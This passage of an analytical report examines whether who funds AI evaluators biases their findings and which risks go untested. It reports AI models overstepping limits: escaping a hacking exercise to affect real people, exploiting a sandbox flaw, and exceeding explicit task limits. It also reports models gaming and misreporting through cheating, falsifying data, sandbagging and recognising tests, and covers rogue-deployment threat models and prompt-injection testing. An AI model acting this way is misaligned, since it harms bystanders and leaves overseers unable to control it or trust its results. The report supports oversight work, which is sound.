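Other fields have tested whether who pays auditors affects what they report. The best experiment comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and colleagues published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

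They worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 plants for two years. They chose 233 plants at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid every auditor the same flat fee, which was high enough to cover proper measurements.
- Independent engineers returned to some of the plants and repeated the readings.
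- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The engineers also took readings at plants under the old system. Auditors there reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, but the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit.

Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems were more honest under the new one, so the rules seem to have mattered more than the auditors' character. Plants in the new system then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters.

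The experiment is strong evidence that auditors can give false reports when the companies they audit choose and pay them. It applies most directly to commercial AI auditors that compete for developers' business. But it can't show that changing who pays would be enough, because the researchers made that change together with others. Donations to METR change only the source of the money. Anthropic still decides whether to work with METR, and nobody routinely repeats METR's measurements.

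An engineer can check a pollution audit by measuring the smoke from a chimney again and comparing it with a legal limit, while experts still disagree about how to measure whether a model would escape human control. An auditor in Gujarat who lost a client could find another among the hundreds of plants there. Losing a client is more serious for an AI evaluator because there are so few frontier developers, and this could increase the pressure on paid evaluators. But METR and SecureBio publish their methods and have scientific reputations to protect, so it would be difficult for them to invent results the way some of Gujarat's auditors did.

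### Drug studies and choices that are hard to see

Medical research is a closer comparison for bias without fraud. In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues updated *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review for Cochrane, which combines the results of medical studies. The review covered 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that a treatment worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable conclusion. If 50 out of 100 other studies reported that a treatment worked, about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones would.

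Ordinary checks of study quality didn't explain the difference. Sponsored studies did as well as the others on most of these checks and somewhat better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who got which treatment), but their conclusions agreed with their own results less often. A company can also get a better result by comparing its drug with a weak alternative, or by choosing an outcome on which the drug is likely to do well, and a reader who checked only whether the researchers had followed their methods would miss this.

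AI evaluators' results can depend heavily on how they choose to run and score their tests. METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon differed more than twentyfold, depending on how it treated the model's cheating, and a higher token cap raised results on AISI's hacking tests about sevenfold. An evaluator who wanted to please a developer could choose the setting that gave the result the developer preferred and defend that choice honestly. METR published all three figures, which is a good protection against this bias.

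The Cochrane evidence also has limits. Companies choose which studies to fund and may favour drugs that are more likely to work, which would account for some of the gap. The review found no clear difference in how often studies reported favourable results on harms, but only four papers had usable data, so it could easily have missed a difference. The uncertainty about harms matters for AI because most safety evaluations look for them.

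Drug companies often design their studies and control the data, whereas METR and SecureBio keep control of their methods. The review's findings therefore probably apply less to outside evaluators than to the 68% of evaluations in system cards that developers run on their own products with their own money.

### Evidence about AI evaluators

There seems to be no comparable experiment on AI evaluators, or even a study comparing the findings of donor-funded and paid evaluators. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* describes where the money comes from but doesn't measure its effect on the results. Individual cases are at best weak evidence of an effect.

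The most useful case is probably FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that OpenAI paid Epoch AI to develop. OpenAI got access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI's contract stopped it from revealing OpenAI's role until around the time OpenAI announced a record FrontierMath score for its o3 model in December 2024. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems didn't know about OpenAI's role, and Epoch AI later said that it should have pushed harder for permission to tell them.

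In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 and reported a score of about 10%. OpenAI had announced more than 25%. The two tests used different versions of the model and of the problem set, and probably different amounts of compute, so the gap doesn't prove that OpenAI's number was wrong. But Epoch published the lower score even though OpenAI had paid it. Keeping the payment secret did more damage than any visible effect the payment had on the score, because the secrecy made people doubt results that may have been sound.

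For a broader test, researchers could add each evaluator's funders to the Belfer Center's collection of 449 evaluation reports and see whether evaluators with money from developers report fewer serious problems. The result would be hard to interpret because evaluators study different risks and developers may hire the ones they expect to be friendly. Duflo and colleagues solved that problem with random assignment and repeated measurements.

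A second evaluator could repeat a sample of AI tests fairly cheaply by reusing the tasks and human baselines. Rerunning ten of the 50 long software tasks in the earlier example, with five attempts per task and a cap of 50 million tokens per attempt, would cost at most $12,500 in tokens. The second evaluator would also need staff time and the developer's permission.

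## Which risks and models go untested when capacity is short

An evaluator that repeats someone else's test has less time for risks nobody has tested. Its staff's expertise and its funders' priorities often determine in advance what it tests. A team of virologists will test for biological risks, and a donor worried about catastrophe is unlikely to pay for a study of biased hiring advice. Most of the money comes from a few funders, so a risk that none of them cares about may have no outside tester.

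Agreements with developers also limit which risks evaluators test. METR tested Claude Mythos 5.2 under an unpaid agreement "for AI R&D assessment", which meant studying whether the model could automate AI research and development. METR would probably have picked this subject anyway, because people may struggle to oversee a company whose research is largely automated. But testing how Mythos 5.2 handles biology questions or talks to children would probably have required different terms or a different evaluator.

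Testing a risk is also much cheaper if a computer can check whether the model succeeded. Otherwise evaluators need specialists, and for nuclear weapons those specialists need security clearances.

### Hacking and biology

Hacking is probably the easiest dangerous ability to score. In a capture-the-flag exercise, for example, a model has to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and it either gets the data or doesn't. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded every time in simulated network attacks and in finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored 52% on evasion, up from Sol's 51%, and didn't break into fully hardened targets.

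After scores like these, evaluators need a harder test. AISI's newest is Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) describes testing three OpenAI models on it with their hacking safeguards off. Both Astra models solved it, although it was AISI's hardest network to date. Even in the best-covered area, a well-funded institute has to keep building harder tests.

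Hacking tests can also go badly wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers 43 runs in which AISI gave Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag exercise with internet access and without the usual hacking safeguards. In nine runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. AISI no longer allows internet access by default in these tests.

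That accident produced evidence about a different risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment (a model acting against people's intentions) from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in hacking evaluations. An outside partner testing Mythos 5.1 also saw it exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment for the test, to read files outside it. Anthropic rated this as low severity. A hacking test can therefore reveal a good deal about whether a model stays under control, if someone has time to read the records as well as the scores.

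Biology tests need more expert labour, and outsiders do much of their work on paper or in simulation. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test by Sequitur Research in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory and design checks on its results. SecureBio's assessment of the same model used written questions, computer tasks and interviews with virologists. Neither assessment can show whether a novice following the model's advice would succeed with real cells and equipment.

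Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2 includes an exercise that comes somewhat closer, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. In a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Participants' opinions are also weaker evidence than an uplift trial, which compares people who use AI with people who do not. Most outside evaluators cannot afford to run such a trial on every release.

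Chemical and nuclear weapons seem to get less outside attention than biology. All of SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra were about biology, although OpenAI assesses biological and chemical threats as one category. The other two categories OpenAI assessed were hacking and AI self-improvement, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), so nuclear weapons had no category of their own. Governments may be testing for chemical and nuclear risks in secret, which would be sensible, but then the public can't know how thorough the tests are.

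### Loss of control

Outside evaluators give loss of control a lot of attention, but their results are much harder to interpret. OpenAI's July card for GPT-5.6 includes AISI's tests of the model's alignment and of how well people can monitor it. Apollo Research tested the model for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, a summary by the analyst firm Futurum Group, reports the same two organisations' findings on September's model. AISI saw the model exceed the limits of its task in a minority of cases, even when those limits were explicit. Some of these actions were simulated supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that others rely on. Apollo's results were mixed, although the model falsified data much less often than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

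A model may behave well in such a test because it recognises the test. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra. In its spring assessment of four developers, METR put little weight on benchmarks of models' inclinations or on artificial demonstrations of misbehaviour. It relied more on incidents, the incentives that training creates and the findings of the companies' own red teams. A government may therefore learn less from several clean results on loss of control than from one hacking test in which the model gets the data.

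### Manipulation and everyday harms

Manipulation is difficult to test cheaply because the outcome depends on how people react. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic tested whether a version trained without safeguards could run an influence campaign against simulated targets. The model scored within the range Anthropic associates with its "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the test had probably become too easy and simulated people may not react as real people do.

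A better test would expose volunteers to the model and measure whether they changed their minds or their behaviour. It would need many volunteers, because most attempts at persuasion have small effects, and researchers would have to avoid harming the people who took part. An outside evaluator could run this test after release with a paid account, but it would cost far more than running another hacking benchmark.

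Developers do test for everyday harms. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 has sections on child safety, suicide and self-harm, eating disorders, political bias, discrimination and elections. The child safety section is two pages long and the one on bias and elections is about seven, while alignment takes up almost 50. Page counts are a crude measure of effort, but the difference is large.

One of Anthropic's discrimination tests is the public Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, so a system card can include outsiders' methods even when the developer runs the test. Using a public benchmark is cheap and makes results easier to compare, but the developer still chooses the settings and decides which results to discuss.

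OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a card for an October update, covers the safety of users under 18 and conversations with simulated users in mental distress. It also covers how the models perform in cases users have flagged. An outsider would struggle to repeat that test because OpenAI holds the flagged conversations.

Testing for many other everyday harms requires no special access. A university team with a paid account could ask a model to rank the same job application under different names, or pose as a teenager asking about dieting. The developer doesn't have to agree to these tests, so if nobody runs them, the likely reasons are too little money, too few staff, and evaluators' own choices about what to test.

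### Outside tests of four models

The table lists outside tests of four models from autumn 2026, drawn from the system cards, commentary on them and evaluators' own reports. "Loss of control" includes alignment tests and METR's work on research automation. Dates are release dates.

| Model | Hacking | Biology | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (1 September) | External testers, on safeguards | – | METR |
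| GPT-6 Astra (3 September) | AISI, Irregular | SecureBio | AISI, Apollo Research |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 (9 November) | – | – | METR, AISI |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (17 November) | AISI | SecureBio, Sequitur Research | AISI |

None of these tests was mainly about manipulation, discrimination or harm to children. That fits the idea that outside evaluators work mostly on catastrophic risks, but four models are far too few to prove it. A model marked with a dash may still have been tested. Anthropic said in October that it was working with SecureBio, which may have tested Mythos 5.2 without a public report.

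All four models come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which have both agreed to host embedded evaluators and are probably more open than most developers. Cards from Google, xAI, Meta or a Chinese developer could look different. The table treats all tests alike, whether they took a day or a month, and leaves out some outside work, such as attempts to trick Mythos 5.1 with instructions hidden in material it reads.

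The same few organisations did much of the testing. AISI ran tests in three of the four rows, and METR tested both Anthropic models. If AISI lost access or political support, several gaps in testing would open at once.

### Models that outsiders rarely see

Companies that invite fewer testers are easy to overlook because fewer reports cover them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 covered four companies. It did not cover any Chinese developer or xAI, whose Grok model produced millions of sexualised images. Companies could leave without an announcement, so it isn't clear whether the absent ones refused, withdrew or were never invited.

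Outside evaluators can test Chinese open-weight models without the developer's agreement, so a lack of tests must come mostly from limited staff or compute, or from evaluators' priorities. AISI's comparison of two such models with closed ones was about hacking. Similar work on biology would be at least as useful, because the developer can't recall a downloaded model, and a user with enough hardware can train away its refusals.

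To test an open-weight model, an evaluator has to find the hardware to run it, without free tokens from a developer. Unless the developer shares the weights early, testing can't start until they are public. The results then come too late to change the release, though governments and companies can still use them to prepare.

Outsiders can't test internal models at all without the company's help. On 15 July, the cut-off date for Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's most capable model was Model 2, an internal model slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. METR's observations on Mythos 5.2 date from 47 days before its release, and until the release anyone without an agreement with Anthropic couldn't test the model.

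A late change can also make an outside test out of date before release. In April, OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking misuse and had confirmed the fix in its own campaigns with external red-teamers. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI could not properly test the final configuration. The public therefore had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked. It may well have worked, but checking such claims is the main reason to involve AISI.

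A late change to GPT-6.2 Astra restored its refusals to help people get round DNA screening, and SecureBio measured the effect. After release, a developer could make a change that removes such refusals when no outside evaluator is testing the model.

Few evaluators have staff to spare for testing model updates. When OpenAI updated GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 7 October, METR was in the middle of its eleven-week study of Anthropic, and SecureBio was less than three weeks from getting access to GPT-6.2 Astra. Automatically rerunning earlier tests after each update would catch some changes without taking much of specialists' time. This would work well for detecting changes in refusals, but less well for new abilities that the earlier tests don't measure.

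### The gaps in METR's work

METR's work in 2026 helps separate gaps in testing caused by a lack of staff from those with other causes, because it describes the terms of its assessments in unusual detail. For the spring risk report, METR asked whether AI agents inside the four companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. It assessed the agents' means, motive and opportunity, and concluded that they could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but couldn't make it highly robust against a company's efforts to find and stop it.

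A company could also lose control of an agent that stays on its computers and does only the jobs people gave it, if the agent does safety research slightly badly or puts a hidden flaw into the next model. A study of rogue deployments doesn't directly measure this risk. The narrower scope looks mainly like a choice, and a reasonable one for a pilot, since a rogue deployment is specific enough to investigate, though a larger team might have studied both.

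Limited access probably did more than limited capacity to keep METR to four companies. METR needed internal models and private information, which it could get only from companies that agreed. Still, with a staff of about 35, it would have struggled to study eight companies even if all had volunteered.

The report was also less useful because it came out on 19 May, 64 days after METR's assessment window closed on 16 March. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and it tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. More staff could have shortened the delay, but METR spent some of the time writing private reports and getting companies' approval to use their information.

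The clearest shortage of capacity came in June, when METR's hard software tasks proved too easy for Mythos 5. METR needed harder tasks, which more access to the model would not have supplied. It did find some weaknesses by reading the model's work. In an open-ended research task, for example, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

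In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's October review of Anthropic's August risk report, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work "relatively lightweight". They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They didn't have the employee-like access that Anthropic announced for METR on 15 October, because Anthropic had engaged them before then. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

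Jurkovic and colleagues tended to agree that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". This finding is useful and took fairly little work, but if the low risk depends on limited abilities, a more capable model could pose a higher risk, so someone would have to repeat the review soon.

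The section METR reviewed also covers some of the indirect undermining that the spring report left out. In it, Anthropic discusses "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model would deliberately underperform across many tasks, and argues that its safeguards would probably limit the harm. METR could assess the written argument, but testing it would have required access to Anthropic's models, monitoring records and staff.

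Another METR team was meanwhile studying the automated research section of the same risk report, using what METR calls "extensive other non-public data". The two sections deal with different risks, so the reviews aren't a controlled comparison. But the team with more data could check Anthropic's claims against evidence from outside the report, which Jurkovic and colleagues couldn't do.

METR attributes the lightweight review mainly to limited access. The review's overlap with the larger study of Anthropic suggests that staffing may have mattered too. METR could have moved some people from that study to the misalignment review, but without better access they would mostly have reread the same document. To study both subjects in depth, METR would have needed more people and access to more of Anthropic's records.

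Anthropic's redactions caused the gaps in METR's November account of AI research at the company. METR had already seen the redacted evidence, so hiring more researchers wouldn't have let it publish that evidence.

### Whether to concentrate on catastrophes

Many evaluators would defend these priorities. When specialists are few, it makes sense to start with harms that nobody can undo. A developer can fix a model that gives biased advice about job applicants after people complain, but correcting a model that has helped someone release a dangerous virus won't help the people already infected. Anthropic's risk report similarly covers only catastrophic risks.

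The timing of access also supports this view. A discrimination test can start when a model goes on sale, but a test of whether it helps with biological weapons is most useful while the developer can still delay the release. If SecureBio had spent its nineteen days with GPT-6.2 Astra on everyday harms, OpenAI might have released the model without knowing that its trained refusals had almost disappeared for one dangerous task.

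Researchers who study everyday harms reply that these are already happening, while estimates of catastrophe depend on the judgement of a small group of experts and donors. They can also dispute that complaints will fix everyday harms. A job applicant will probably never find out that a model ranked them too low. A teenager who receives dangerous advice may not report it, and a later correction doesn't undo the injury.

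When testing happens after release, many people may also encounter a problem before any outsider looks for it. The images from Grok show how quickly an everyday harm can spread. Preventing that harm wouldn't have required expertise in virology or a security clearance, but xAI would have had to act on a warning.

There is a strong case for having specialists who can test for catastrophic risks put those risks first. Moving a virologist to a study of hiring bias would weaken biology testing and add little to the study. The case for giving catastrophic risks priority in new funding is weaker, because testing for everyday harms requires different people and much less security. A funder with £200,000 could probably get more from university tests of released models than from a small addition to METR's payroll. Studies of emotional dependence on AI would be harder, since researchers would have to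 follow real users for months.

Manipulation fits badly into either camp's priorities because it ranges from an everyday harm, such as a model persuading one person to send money to a stranger, to a possible political catastrophe if a model manipulates millions of voters. Groups that specialise in weapons or rogue agents may leave it to social scientists, who rarely get access to models before release. Developers then do most of the testing themselves, and Anthropic's test of Mythos 5.1 was inconclusive.
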